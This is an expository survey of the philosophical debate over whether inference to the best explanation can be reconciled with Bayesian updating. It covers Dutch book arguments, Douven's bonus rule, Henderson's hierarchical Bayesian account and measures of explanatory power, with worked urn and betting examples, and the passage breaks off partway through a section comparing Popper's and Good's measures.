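# Reconciling inference to the best explanation with Bayesian reasoning

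## Why are inference to the best explanation and Bayes' rule said to conflict?

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) is the practice of believing a hypothesis, or becoming more confident in it, because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. Philosophers often call it "abduction" and list it as a third kind of inference, beside deduction and induction. Bayesians represent a degree of belief as a number from 0 to 1, called a credence, and hold that new evidence should change credences only in accordance with the probability calculus. Both are plausible accounts of good scientific reasoning, but the probability calculus contains no term for explanation. Since the late 1980s, philosophers have argued over whether one person can consistently follow both.

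The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) opens with everyday examples, including one in which someone walks into the kitchen in the morning and finds a plate, a cup, breadcrumbs, butter, jam and an empty milk carton on the table. She concludes that a housemate got up for a midnight snack and was too tired to clear up. Her evidence does not entail this, since a burglar might have stopped for a bite or a housemate might have laid out the scene to fool her, and she has no statistics on the matter. She settles on the snack because the other explanations are contrived. The astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier reasoned similarly when each explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by positing an unseen planet, Neptune, which was discovered soon afterwards.

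The philosopher Gilbert Harman appears to have coined the name in 1965, as Frank Cabrera notes in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, an overview of the literature. In Harman's version, we infer that the best explanation is true. Later writers often infer only that it is probably true or, weaker still, that the evidence supports it. Explanations are usually judged by virtues such as simplicity, scope and unification, none of which is very precise.

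"Best" is also ambiguous, as Peter Lipton pointed out in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991, second edition 2004). It can mean the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable one, or the loveliest, which would give the most understanding if true. That opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power" is very likely but explains almost nothing, while a conspiracy theory may connect many separate facts and be almost certainly false. Lipton argued that IBE is interesting only as a claim about loveliness, because advice to infer the likeliest explanation hardly helps someone who is trying to find out which explanation is likeliest. The substantive claim is that loveliness is a guide to likeliness, but Bayesians regard the question of how to judge likeliness as already settled.

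### Bayes' rule and a three-ball urn

Bayes' rule is a norm for learning. On learning evidence E, a person should make her new credence in a hypothesis equal to her old credence in it conditional on E. For a set of rival hypotheses H1 to Hn, exactly one of which is true, this comes to

new credence in Hi = P(E | Hi) P(Hi) / [P(E | H1) P(H1) + … + P(E | Hn) P(Hn)]

P(Hi) is the prior, the credence in the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | Hi) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To get the posteriors, one multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood, then normalises the products, or rescales them so that they add up to 1.

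Richard Pettigrew (2020), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, illustrates Bayes' rule with an urn of three balls. Hypothesis H1 is that two are violet and one is green, and H2 is that one is violet and two are green. Each has a prior of 1/2. Someone then draws a violet ball at random, which has a likelihood of 2/3 on H1 and 1/3 on H2. These likelihoods follow from David Lewis's Principal Principle, a norm that many Bayesians add to the basic theory, which says that credence in an event, given that its chance is r, should be r. Prior times likelihood is 1/3 for H1 and 1/6 for H2, and normalising gives H1 a posterior of 2/3.

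So far, inference to the best explanation and Bayes' rule agree. H1 is the better explanation of a violet draw because it makes that draw less surprising, and it also ends up with the higher credence. Bas van Fraassen treated everyday cases similarly in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). He wrote that when he sees dirty dishes and concludes that someone has eaten, he makes no special inference, because he already thought it highly probable that someone has been eating, given dirty dishes. On this view, explanation adds nothing. Inference to the best explanation conflicts with Bayes' rule only if explanatory success should raise a credence further than the prior and likelihood already have.

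### A bonus for the best explanation

A rule with exactly this feature is the main object of the dispute. Van Fraassen sketched it in order to reject it. Igor Douven, its chief defender, later made it precise, and Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, calls it EXPL:

new credence in Hi = [P(E | Hi) P(Hi) + bonus for Hi] / [the sum of that same quantity over all the hypotheses]

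The bonus is a fixed amount c for the hypothesis that best explains the evidence and zero for the others. If several hypotheses tie for best, they share it. Setting c to zero turns EXPL back into Bayes' rule.

With c = 0.1 and the same violet draw, H1 scores 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.433, while H2 still scores 1/6, or about 0.167. Normalising gives H1 a credence of 13/18, or about 0.72, compared with 0.67 under Bayes' rule.

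Douven's rule gives the bonus to the hypothesis that best explains all the draws so far, rather than the latest draw alone. Suppose the violet ball goes back into the urn and the next draw is green. H2 explains the green ball better, so it would get the whole bonus if only the latest draw counted. But one violet and one green ball together fit both hypotheses equally well, so under Douven's rule they share the bonus. A Bayesian doesn't have to make this choice, because updating the current probabilities on the latest draw gives the same posterior as updating the original probabilities on all the draws.

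### Van Fraassen's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable given a person's credences, that together guarantee a loss. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who adopts a rule like EXPL is open to one. In his example, a Bayesian named Peter is about to watch throws of a die of unknown bias. Peter considers ten possible biases equally probable, with chances of an ace ranging from 0.1 to 1. After four aces in a row, Bayes' rule would put his credence in a fifth at 0.87. A Preacher persuades him to give extra credit to more explanatory hypotheses, so he now plans to set his credence at 0.9 after four aces.

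A friend who knows of the plan sells Peter three bets at prices Peter considers fair. The first pays $10,000 if the first four throws are aces and the fifth is not, the second pays $1,300 if the first four are not all aces, and the third pays $300 if they are. Peter pays $1,371.72 in total. If the first four throws are not all aces, he collects $1,300. If they are, he collects $300 and sells the first bet back for $1,000, because his credence that the fifth throw will miss is by then only 0.1. Either way he gets back $1,300, so he loses $71.72.

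The urn example shows the mechanism with less arithmetic. Suppose the agent plans to follow EXPL with c = 0.1, and a ticket pays $36 if H1 is true.

Before the draw, she makes two bets. She sells this ticket for $24, because her credence in H1 given violet is 2/3, and the sale is void if the ball is green. She also pays $1 for a ticket worth $2 if the ball is violet, which is fair at her credence of 1/2. If the ball is violet, her credence in H1 rises to 13/18 and she buys the first ticket back for $26.

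| | Violet ball | Green ball |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at $24 and repurchase at $26 | −$2 | $0 |
| Side bet on violet | +$1 | −$1 |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 |

She loses 1/36 of the ticket's value whichever colour is drawn, and she could have worked this out beforehand. Without the side bet, she would lose only on a violet draw. The side bet spreads the loss over both outcomes. Any bonus above zero makes her selling price differ from her buying price, so a smaller c reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

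Lewis presented the general result behind both stories in a Princeton seminar in the 1970s. He showed that a bookmaker can build such a set of bets against anyone who plans to update by a rule other than Bayes'. This leads to van Fraassen's dilemma for a probabilistic version of IBE, which is redundant if it agrees with Bayes' rule and incoherent if it disagrees.

Van Fraassen's argument applies only to someone who commits in advance to a rule other than Bayes' rule. He called himself "a probabilist, though not a Bayesian", and he denied that rationality requires anyone to follow Bayes' rule. If someone waits for the evidence and then makes up her mind, perhaps by considering explanations, the bookmaker can't plan around the odds she will later accept. A defender of EXPL can't avoid the argument this way, because EXPL is a rule.

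### Douven's two replies

In *Inference to the Best Explanation is Coherent* (1998), and again in a 1999 journal article, Douven proposed a way to infer to the best explanation "free of charge". The agent should choose a different prior, one from which Bayes' rule leads to the posteriors that EXPL would have produced. Peter, for example, lost money because he priced "four aces, then a miss" at $325.05, in line with his old credences. Had he already held the credence that fits his later 0.9, he would have paid $253.33. The three bets would then have cost him exactly $1,300, and his friend would have gained nothing.

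In the urn example, the agent can keep a credence of 1/2 in violet and divide it into 13/36 for "violet and H1" and 5/36 for "violet and H2". For green, she reverses the figures, with 5/36 for "green and H1" and 13/36 for "green and H2". Her credence in H1 conditional on violet is then 13/18 from the start, so she buys and sells at the same price and the Dutch book no longer works.

Pettigrew objects that this prior breaks the Principal Principle. Under the new credences, the probability of a violet draw given H1 is also 13/18, but the chance is 2/3, because under H1 two of the three balls are violet. Changing the overall credence in violet cannot correct the likelihoods on both H1 and H2. That credence would have to be 10/23 to get the right likelihood on H1, and the credence in green would have to be 10/23 to get the right likelihood on H2. But the two credences must add up to 1, and both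 likelihoods can be right only if the bonus is zero.

The agent also loses money this way, but only on average, whereas a Dutch book guarantees a loss. She will now pay $13 for a ticket worth $18 if the ball is violet, with her money back if H2 is true, and another $13 for a ticket worth $18 if it is green, with her money back if H1 is true. Whichever urn she has, one bet is refunded and the other gives her a two-in-three chance of $18, which is worth $12. She may win on a single draw, but given the true chances her average loss is $1.

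Douven answers that the agent can foresee such losses and refuse the last bet. Pettigrew replies that the same answer would excuse people whose credences violate the probability axioms, since they can foresee their losses just as well. More seriously, when the agent reaches the last bet, accepting it still has a higher expected value by her credences than refusing it, even after she takes into account the bets she has already made. Pettigrew adds that switching priors without new evidence also departs from Bayes' rule, and that a bookmaker could exploit this. This last point applies only to someone who held the ordinary prior first, not to an agent who had the adjusted prior all along.

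The objection from the Principal Principle is the stronger one, but it depends on known chances, such as those of draws from an urn. Nobody knows the chance of breadcrumbs on the kitchen table given a midnight snack, so in a case like that a prior that favours good explanations need not violate anything. An agent who adopts such a prior still follows Bayes' rule, however, so she is no longer a rival to the Bayesian.

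In his second reply, Douven grants the Dutch book but questions how much it matters. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms had observed in the early 1990s that a loss in one respect may be worth a gain in another. Douven compares the case to eating in a restaurant. The bill is a certain and foreseeable loss that cooking at home would prevent, but dining out is not irrational if the meal is worth the money. The benefit he claims for EXPL is that it often assigns a high credence to the true hypothesis sooner than Bayes' rule does.

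Pettigrew partly agrees. Few people will ever face the very specific bets that expose the flaw, so he does not think vulnerability to a sure loss is enough on its own to make credences irrational. This concession makes van Fraassen's argument much less decisive. It also means that Douven's case depends entirely on whether the benefit is real and large enough.

### Best explanations that contradict each other

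In *Inference to the Best Explanation Made Incoherent*, Nevin Climenhaga (2017) raises a later objection that does not involve a plan, a bookmaker or the passage of time. It starts from the fact that people explain the same thing at several levels. A doctor may trace a headache to both high blood pressure and smoking. Such explanations are usually compatible, but Climenhaga constructs a case in which they cannot be.

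There are four urns with four balls each. U1 holds only white balls, U2 two black and two white, U3 three black and one white, and U4 only black. Two tosses of a fair coin decide which urn to use. If the first lands heads, the second selects between U1 and U4, and if the first lands tails, the second selects between U2 and U3. Someone then draws a black ball from the chosen urn.

U4 is the urn that best explains the black ball, since it makes black certain and all four urns were equally probable beforehand. Tails is the result of the first toss that best explains it, since the probability of black is 5/8 on tails and 1/2 on heads. But U4 is only possible on heads, so a person who simply believes the best explanation at each level believes two things that cannot both be true.

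EXPL has the same problem with credences. Bayes' rule gives tails 5/9 and U4 4/9. These add up to 1, as they should, since exactly one of the two is true after a black ball. With a bonus of 1/8 at each level, tails gets 7/11 and U4 gets 6/11, for a total of 13/11. The agent will therefore pay $7 for a ticket that pays $11 if tails is true and $6 for a ticket that pays $11 if U4 is true. She makes both bets at the same moment, spending $13 to collect $11 whichever is true.

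Some defenders of IBE would infer an explanation only if it is good enough, and one might read "good enough" as requiring a high probability. Climenhaga uses a jury example to argue that this requirement would not remove the conflict. After the jurors learn that the killer used a revolver, three equally probable scenarios remain: Plum planned the killing for money, Plum killed in self-defence without planning, or Green planned a killing in self-defence. "Plum did it", "it was self-defence" and "it was planned" each have a probability of 2/3, and each explains the revolver better than its alternative does. But no scenario contains all three, so jurors who inferred each of them would accept claims that cannot all be true. With more levels of explanation, similar cases arise for any threshold short of certainty.

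The obvious repair is to give the bonus at one level only and derive every other credence from the result. If the urns get the bonus, U4 and heads each have credence 6/11 and tails has 5/11. These credences are coherent, but tails now has less than the 5/9 it had under Bayes' rule, even though it explains the evidence better than heads does. Climenhaga considers a version in which the bonus goes only to complete descriptions of the world, and objects that nobody can formulate such descriptions, let alone reason with them. He concedes that his argument does not definitively rule out a restricted EXPL. In the three-ball urn example, which has only one level, the rule produces coherent probabilities. But a defender of the restricted rule needs a reason to favour one level over another, and juries and doctors care about several levels at once.

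Those who want explanation to count are left with two options. The first, which Lipton took, is to use explanatory considerations within Bayes' rule to guide the choice of priors and likelihoods, instead of giving the best explanation extra probability afterwards. Climenhaga leans toward a similar view, but he wants credences to conform to objective probabilities, which explanatory considerations help determine, and would give up updating rules altogether. The second option, which Douven took, is to depart from Bayes' rule openly and show that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks.

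## Can explanatory considerations do their work inside Bayes' rule?

Compatibilism is the view that IBE and Bayes' rule can both be right. Its defenders usually try to show that explanatory considerations can guide the choice of priors and likelihoods, which Bayes' rule does not supply.

### Explanation as a shortcut

People are bad at calculating probabilities, so Lipton suggested in the second edition of his book that they approximate Bayes' rule by thinking about explanations, which comes more naturally. To judge a likelihood, a person can ask how well the hypothesis would explain the evidence. To judge a prior, she can ask how simple the hypothesis is and how well it fits what she already believes. Explanatory thinking can also show her which evidence is relevant. In the kitchen example, someone who wonders about a burglar may realise that a burglar would also explain a broken lock, and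 check the door.

Finnur Dellsén (2018), in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*, agrees that explanatory thinking can be a useful shortcut, but argues that people can usually use it only to compare how probable hypotheses are, not to work out how probable each one is. He imagines a detective who finds a woman shot dead in her home. Her brother reported the death, and there is no suicide note. The detective thinks of three explanations: the brother shot her, she shot herself, or the brother hired an assassin. The hypothesis that the brother shot her explains the lack of a note better than suicide does, so it has a higher likelihood. It also has a higher prior than the assassin hypothesis, because hired assassins are very rare. The detective can therefore rank it first without assigning numerical probabilities.

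To calculate the probability that the brother is guilty, she would have to normalise over every possible explanation, including those she has never considered. Suppose, for illustration, that prior times likelihood is 0.06 for his guilt, and 0.02 and 0.01 for her other two hypotheses. If there are no other possibilities, the probability that he is guilty is 2/3. If explanations she hasn't thought of contribute another 0.09, it is only 1/3. That difference would matter to a jury, even though his guilt is the most probable of her three hypotheses in both cases.

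Lipton had suggested getting around this by comparing a hypothesis with its own negation. If "the brother shot her" beats "the brother did not shoot her", its probability is above 1/2. Dellsén replies that the negation explains nothing, because it gives no cause of death, so any explanation would beat its negation on explanatory power. If greater explanatory power always meant a higher likelihood, the evidence would raise the probability of every hypothesis in a complete set of rivals. That is impossible, since their probabilities must add up to 1 both before and after the evidence is taken into account.

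Dellsén allows an exception when there is good reason to think that every alternative, including unknown ones, would be a very poor explanation. He thinks the atomic theory of matter is such a case, and that its probability is close to 1. Otherwise, he limits IBE to choosing a working hypothesis. The detective, for example, will question the brother and look for gunpowder on his sleeve before she looks into his sister's mental health. Even here the shortcut can mislead, because a less probable hypothesis may be worth pursuing first if it is much easier to test.

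### Explanation as a constraint on priors

Explanatory reasoning is a useful shortcut for a Bayesian only if it leads to roughly the posteriors she would reach by Bayes' rule. Subjective Bayesians, who form the largest school, allow any priors that obey the probability axioms. Someone could start with a high credence that burglars like to fake the signs of a midnight snack. If she found such signs and updated by Bayes' rule, a subjective Bayesian could not fault her for blaming a burglar rather than her housemate. Thinking about good explanations would point her toward the housemate, so it would not help her approximate her own posteriors.

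Jonathan Weisberg (2009), in *Locating IBE in the bayesian framework*, concludes that van Fraassen's argument causes compatibilists more trouble than they usually admit. He also concludes that IBE fits badly with subjective Bayesianism, because IBE is supposed to tell people what they ought to infer, whatever their starting opinions. He therefore turns to a less subjective Bayesianism, on which there is a correct prior distribution and a person's credences should equal its probabilities conditional on her total evidence. Explanatory considerations help determine which distribution is correct.

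One of Weisberg's examples uses Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". In a simple version, an emerald is grue if it is observed and green, or unobserved and blue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail that every observed emerald is green, so they have the same likelihood and only the priors can favour green. Weisberg borrows a reason for favouring green from Roger White, who argued that the green hypothesis gives a more stable explanation, meaning one on which the observed fact could not easily have been otherwise. On the grue hypothesis, it is a strange coincidence that the observed emeralds are exactly the green ones. Weisberg also suggests giving lower priors to disorderly worlds, whose facts no simple system of laws would cover.

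But Frank Cabrera (2017), in *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?*, finds no good reason why stability or order should make a hypothesis more probable. An appeal to intuition is hardly a defence. An appeal to the past success of explanatory theories must account for Newton's theory of gravity, which had every explanatory virtue and turned out to be false. People also forget elegant theories that failed while remembering those that succeeded, and Cabrera knows of no study that has counted both.

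He adds that whether a virtue makes a hypothesis more probable depends on what else a person knows. British bread prices and the sea level in Venice have both risen over the past few centuries. A hypothesis that linked them through a secret conspiracy would supply a mechanism but be less plausible than coincidence. This problem is serious for a general rule in favour of mechanisms, but less serious for Weisberg's treatment of grue, because almost everyone, including Cabrera, thinks that green deserves the higher prior. The disagreement is over whether the reason is a general principle about explanation or background knowledge about emeralds.

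### Henderson's emergent compatibilism

Leah Henderson's (2014) criticism in *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* applies to both Lipton and Weisberg. On their accounts, Bayesians draw on IBE to assign probabilities, so if they then favour the better explanation, it is because they built the preference in. Henderson asks whether a Bayesian who assigned priors and likelihoods on independent grounds would still favour better explanations. If so, IBE would "emerge" from Bayesian reasoning, and the two would agree because they respond to much the same features of theories.

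Her main example is retrograde motion. Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but roughly every two years it reverses direction for a couple of months. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at rest, explained this with epicycles, small circles that the planets move around while the centre of each circle moves around a larger one. As *The Copernican Revolution from the Inside* describes, he also placed the Earth slightly off-centre and added another off-centre point, the equant, to regulate the planets' speeds. The system predicted planetary positions to within a few degrees.

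Copernicus explained retrograde motion by putting the Earth in orbit around the Sun. The Earth regularly overtakes Mars, which then appears to move backward, as a slower car seems to when a faster one passes it. Copernicus still used circular orbits and needed small epicycles for other irregularities, but he needed none for retrograde motion. Any arrangement in which the Earth and Mars circle the Sun at different speeds will produce it.

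Henderson thinks Copernicus's explanation of retrograde motion is better than Ptolemy's, and an important reason is that it depends on the core of the theory, whereas Ptolemy's depends on auxiliary hypotheses. The claim that the planets circle a stationary Earth gives no reason to expect them to turn back, so Ptolemy had to add an epicycle for each planet and choose a suitable size and speed for it. According to *Parameter Determination*, a chapter on the dispute, the main quantities in Copernicus's system are instead fixed and linked to one another, which impressed even astronomers who rejected the system.

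To show how a Bayesian would register this difference, it helps to separate general theories from their specific versions. "The planets circle the Earth" is a general theory, and each choice of circles, sizes and speeds gives a specific version of it. Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, had already worked out how Bayes' rule applies to such a hierarchy. If a general theory T has specific versions V1 to Vn, then

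P(E | T) = P(E | V1) P(V1 | T) + … + P(E | Vn) P(Vn | T)

The likelihood of a general theory is the average of the likelihoods of its versions, each weighted by its prior given that the general theory is true. For the first version, this prior is P(V1 | T). A theory with one version that fits the evidence very well and many that fit it badly gets a low average.

An illustration with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a rigid theory has a single version, which entails the data. A flexible theory has ten equally weighted versions, of which one entails the data and nine exclude it. The rigid theory has a likelihood of 1 and the flexible theory has a likelihood of 0.1. If the two theories start with equal priors, the posterior of the rigid theory is

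(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0.1) = 10/11

The successful version of the flexible theory fits the data just as well as the rigid theory does, but it started with only a tenth of the flexible theory's prior. The Bayesian has taken account of the nine other ways the flexible theory could have turned out, without adding a penalty for bad explanation.

Henderson and colleagues obtained the same effect with curves. They gave equal priors to polynomial models of different degrees and spread each model's prior evenly over the curves it allows. With only a few data points, the straight-line model had a higher posterior than the more complex models, because most curves in the complex models fit the points badly. As the data accumulated, the complex models became more probable, so enough evidence could overcome the initial preference for simplicity.

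### What the result assumes about priors

How much the rigid theory gains depends on the priors, as variations on the same illustration show.

| Assumption | Likelihood of the flexible theory | Posterior of the rigid theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally weighted versions, equal priors for the two theories | 0.1 | 10/11, or about 0.91 |
| The successful version has 0.9 of the weight | 0.9 | 10/19, or about 0.53 |
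| The nine failures count as a single version, with the same weight as the success | 0.5 | 2/3, or about 0.67 |
| The flexible theory starts out ten times as probable as the rigid one | 0.1 | 1/2 |

Henderson and colleagues point out that the weights need not be exactly equal, as long as they do not heavily favour the versions that fit the data best. This seems reasonable, since a Ptolemaic astronomer who had never watched the sky would have no reason to expect the particular epicycles that produce the observed motions. The prior of the general theory matters too. A sixteenth-century astronomer who thought a moving Earth absurd could accept the whole argument about retrograde motion and still prefer Ptolemy.

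The third row raises a harder problem. An even spread of probability depends on how one counts the versions, including whether nine wrong settings count as nine possibilities or one. Weisberg proposed that explanatory considerations could settle such questions. If nothing else can settle them, Henderson's Bayesian relies on IBE after all. She can probably avoid this in the case of epicycles, because sizes and speeds are quantities, and it is natural to spread probability over a range of them. It is less clear what she should do when the versions of a theory do not differ in a quantity.

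Dellsén, who is sympathetic to Henderson's approach, reads her as relying on standard objective constraints such as the Maximum Entropy Principle, which spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. On that reading, she too needs more than subjective Bayesianism. Her advantage over Weisberg is that Bayesians proposed these constraints for reasons unrelated to explanation.

### Virtues that make a theory less probable

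Cabrera objects to every form of compatibilism on the grounds that several of the explanatory virtues Lipton lists, including mechanism, precision and scope, can make a hypothesis less probable. "The corn in these two fields differs in average height by half a metre" is more precise than "the corn in these two fields differs in average height". But the precise claim entails the vague one, so it cannot be more probable, whatever the evidence. In an example from Wesley Salmon, Newton's theory has greater scope than Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion put together. If we ignore small corrections, it also entails them, so it cannot be more probable than they are.

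Cabrera calls such virtues informational, because they add to a theory's content about the world. He contrasts them with confirmational virtues, which raise a theory's probability. Needing few auxiliary assumptions is often a confirmational virtue, and so is one kind of unification. Suppose two rival hypotheses each give each of two facts a probability of 1/2, but the facts always occur together on one hypothesis and are independent on the other. The unifying hypothesis then gives the pair a probability of 1/2, and its rival gives it 1/4. If the hypotheses have equal priors, the unifying one has a posterior of 2/3 after both facts are observed.

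The objection is strongest against Lipton. A person who followed his whole list would sometimes rate a detailed story as more probable than a bare claim it contains. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy, one of the errors a shortcut to Bayesian reasoning ought to prevent. Dellsén avoids the problem by relying only on explanatory power and prior plausibility. Weisberg's constraints can't help with these cases, since no choice of priors can make a claim more probable than something it entails.

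Compatibilists can answer that a theory and its own consequences are not rivals, and the hierarchy makes this answer precise. Every straight line is a quadratic curve whose squared term is zero, so "the curve is a line" can never be more probable than "the curve is a line or a quadratic". Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober had used this point to argue that Bayesians cannot explain why scientists often prefer the linear hypothesis. Henderson and colleagues reply that scientists are choosing between two general theories, each a way of generating curves, and only one can be correct.

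Suppose the linear theory has a probability of 0.6 and the quadratic theory 0.4, and that the quadratic theory assigns a probability of 0.1 to the curve being a straight line. The probability that the curve is a line is then 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.64, and the probability that it is a line or a quadratic is 1. These values satisfy the probability calculus, and the linear theory is still more probable than the quadratic theory. *Inference to the Best Explanation, Bayesianism and the problem of logical constraints* (Henderson, 2022) extends this treatment to other cases, such as the choice between one cause of an event and a combination of causes.

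The same move would help with Newton's theory, which is a rival to the view that falling bodies and planets obey separate laws with no common source. The theory can be more probable than that view, but not more probable than the laws themselves. Cabrera is therefore right that scope as such does not raise probability, but defenders of IBE rarely need to compare a theory with its own consequences. When they compare it with a real rival, whether greater scope counts in its favour depends on the priors and likelihoods in the case. This supports Henderson's approach over a general rule that rewards scope.

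### Does explanation add any evidence?

William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that explanatoriness is "evidentially irrelevant". Yunus Prasetya retells their example in *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* (2025). Suppose someone has data on how often heavy smokers get lung cancer, and on that basis has a credence of 0.6 that Smith, a heavy smoker, has it. She then learns that smoking causes cancer. This explains the data, but her credence about Smith should stay at 0.6, because the explanation adds nothing once the frequencies have fixed the probability.

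In *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant*, Cabrera replies that IBE and Bayesianism could still be compatible even if Roche and Sober are right. Lipton, for instance, never treated explanatory quality as further evidence. He thought it helps people estimate probabilities they don't already have, whereas Roche and Sober's example supplies those probabilities. Henderson can accept their conclusion even more easily, because she holds that the likelihoods already reflect what makes an explanation good. The example is more awkward for Weisberg, because in it an explanatory claim places no constraint on a probability. But he needs such constraints mainly where the data leave the matter open, as with grue.

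In a different reply from 2014, Kevin McCain and Ted Poston accept that the credence stays at 0.6 but argue that the explanation makes it more resilient. Suppose the original data covered 1,000 heavy smokers, of whom 600 had cancer, and a misleading new sample adds 100 heavy smokers without cancer. Someone who relies on frequencies alone should lower her credence about Smith to 600/1,100, or about 0.55. Someone who also knows that smoking causes cancer should lower it less. This difference is real, but Bayesians can represent it as a difference in the two people's credences conditional on further evidence.

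### Acceptance and belief instead of credence

Perhaps IBE tells us what to believe rather than what credences to hold. Harman's original version ended in a belief, while Bayes' rule only gives a hypothesis a probability. Stathis Psillos (2009), in *Inference to the best explanation and bayesianism*, sees a tension here because Bayesian reasoning has no rules for when to accept a hypothesis. Some philosophers have tried to use this gap to show how the two can coexist.

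Cabrera proposes that IBE is a guide to which theories scientists should accept, meaning which ones they should commit to as research programmes. A theory is worth accepting if it has enough probability and enough explanatory content, and the informational virtues supply the content. On this view, a claim like "either it is raining or it isn't" has little value because it explains nothing, even though its probability is 1. Scientists can also accept conflicting theories, even though they could not believe them all. In the late nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the cooling of the Sun that the Earth was too young for Darwin's theory. Some scientists kept working with both evolution and thermodynamics, and the conflict was resolved only after physicists discovered that nuclear fusion powers the Sun.

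Cabrera's proposal makes IBE and Bayes' rule compatible by giving them different jobs, with IBE providing reasons to work on a theory rather than reasons to think it true. Defenders of IBE may think this gives up too much, because scientific realists use IBE to argue that successful theories are true and that electrons, for example, exist.

Prasetya tries to keep the link with belief. He rejects the Lockean thesis, which says that a person is justified in believing a claim exactly when her rational credence in it reaches some threshold. An example from Lara Buchak casts doubt on the thesis. Someone has stolen your phone, and the only suspects are Jake and Barbara. If all you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, your credence that Jake did it should be 10/11, or about 0.91. Buchak holds that you still should not believe that he did.

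Prasetya changes the case so that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but your missing phone had received pictures that prove Jake committed a crime. Your credence in his guilt is again 0.91, but this time belief seems justified. Prasetya thinks this is because Jake's guilt now lets you understand why the phone is missing. He concludes that explanatory virtues can help justify a belief without raising your credence in it.

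Prasetya explains how by using Hannes Leitgeb's theory that belief requires a stably high credence, one that would remain high given anything the person has not ruled out. He argues that good explanations are more stable. For example, astronomers puzzled by the orbit of Uranus kept their confidence in Newton's theory because giving up a theory that explained so much would have forced them to revise many other beliefs.

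This last step is the weakest. People resist a revision because it would be disruptive, but Bayes' rule already determines how far each new finding should lower a credence, however disruptive the result. Detailed explanations can also be less stable than vague ones. Prasetya concedes that a hypothesis about exactly how the chemicals in smoke damage cells is easier to refute than the bare claim that smoking causes cancer. And since Leitgeb defines stability in terms of conditional credences, a Bayesian may be able to distinguish the two phone cases after all, if her credence in Jake's guilt would withstand new evidence better in one than in the other. She would still need a rule for when a credence justifies a belief, but that rule need not involve explanation.

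## Can explanatory power be measured, and does it track the truth?

EXPL gives its bonus to the best explanation, and a compatibilist like Lipton judges likelihoods by how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence. Both approaches require a way to judge how good an explanation is. In *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, Schupbach and Sprenger (2011) proposed a measure of one aspect of this, explanatory power, which is how much less surprising a hypothesis makes the evidence. For example, a prehistoric earthquake is a powerful explanation of bent layers of bedrock if it would make them much less surprising.

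The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who wrote that a good hypothesis would turn a surprising fact into "a matter of course". Bayesians can express this idea using credences, because the less a person expects something, the more it surprises her. A hypothesis h has positive power over evidence e if P(e | h) is higher than P(e), and negative power if it is lower. The measure does not determine whether h explains e. Schupbach and Sprenger apply it only to hypotheses that would explain e if true.

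### One formula from seven conditions

The measure is

power of h over e = [P(h | e) − P(h | not-e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not-e)]

The measure compares credences in the hypothesis, although power concerns how much we expect the evidence. This works because evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis raises the probability of the evidence. In the three-ball urn, the credence in H1 is 2/3 after a violet draw and would have been 1/3 after a green one, so H1 has a power of 1/3 over the violet draw and H2 has a power of −1/3. A hypothesis that entails the evidence scores 1, one that rules it out scores −1, and one that makes no difference to it scores 0.

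Schupbach and Sprenger derive the formula in two stages. They begin with four conditions that settle how explanations rank:

1. Power is a number from −1 to 1 that depends smoothly on P(e), P(h | e) and P(h | not-e).
2. Other things being equal, power increases with the statistical relevance of h and e to each other.
3. Adding a completely irrelevant claim to the hypothesis leaves its power unchanged.
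4. If the falsity of h would guarantee e, power does not depend on the prior of h.

If we add to h the irrelevant claim that a fair coin landed heads, we halve both P(h | e) and P(h | not-e), yet by condition 3 the power must stay the same. Power can therefore depend only on the ratio of these two credences and perhaps on P(e). Conditions 2 and 4 rule out any dependence on P(e) when h makes e less probable, and the smoothness requirement extends this to all other cases. Condition 2 then ensures that power rises with the ratio. Any measure that meets the four conditions must therefore rank explanations by P(h | e) / P(h | not-e), which is 2 for H1 and the violet draw.

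Three more conditions turn this ranking into exact scores. Power must be zero exactly when h and e are independent, and the power of h over e must be the negative of its power over not-e. The formula must also be a ratio of two polynomials of the lowest possible degree in the probabilities of the four combinations of h, e and their negations. The only formula that meets all the conditions is (r − 1) / (r + 1), where r is the ratio from the first stage. This is the measure above.

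The ranking is better supported than the scores. The formula (r² − 1) / (r² + 1) would give H1 a power of 0.6 instead of 1/3, yet it meets every condition except the last, which demands mathematical simplicity. As for the ranking, Schupbach and Sprenger admit that intuitions may be too weak to make a conclusive case for condition 4. Schupbach (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation, Cleaned Up and Made Respectable*, later derived their formula without that condition, by requiring instead that power be 1 exactly when h makes e certain. Cohen (2015), in *On Schupbach and Sprenger’s Measures of Explanatory Power*, simplified several of the original proofs, filled gaps in them and removed the need for the strong smoothness requirement.

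### Brownian motion and a tree frog

Two older measures start from the same idea. Karl Popper proposed [P(e | h) − P(e)] / [P(e | h) + P(e)] in 1959, and the statistician I. J. Good proposed ln[P(e | h) / P(e)] in 1960. H1's power over the violet draw is 0.14 on Popper's measure and 0.29 on Good's. The two measures always rank explanations in the same order, because both increase with P(e | h) / P(e).

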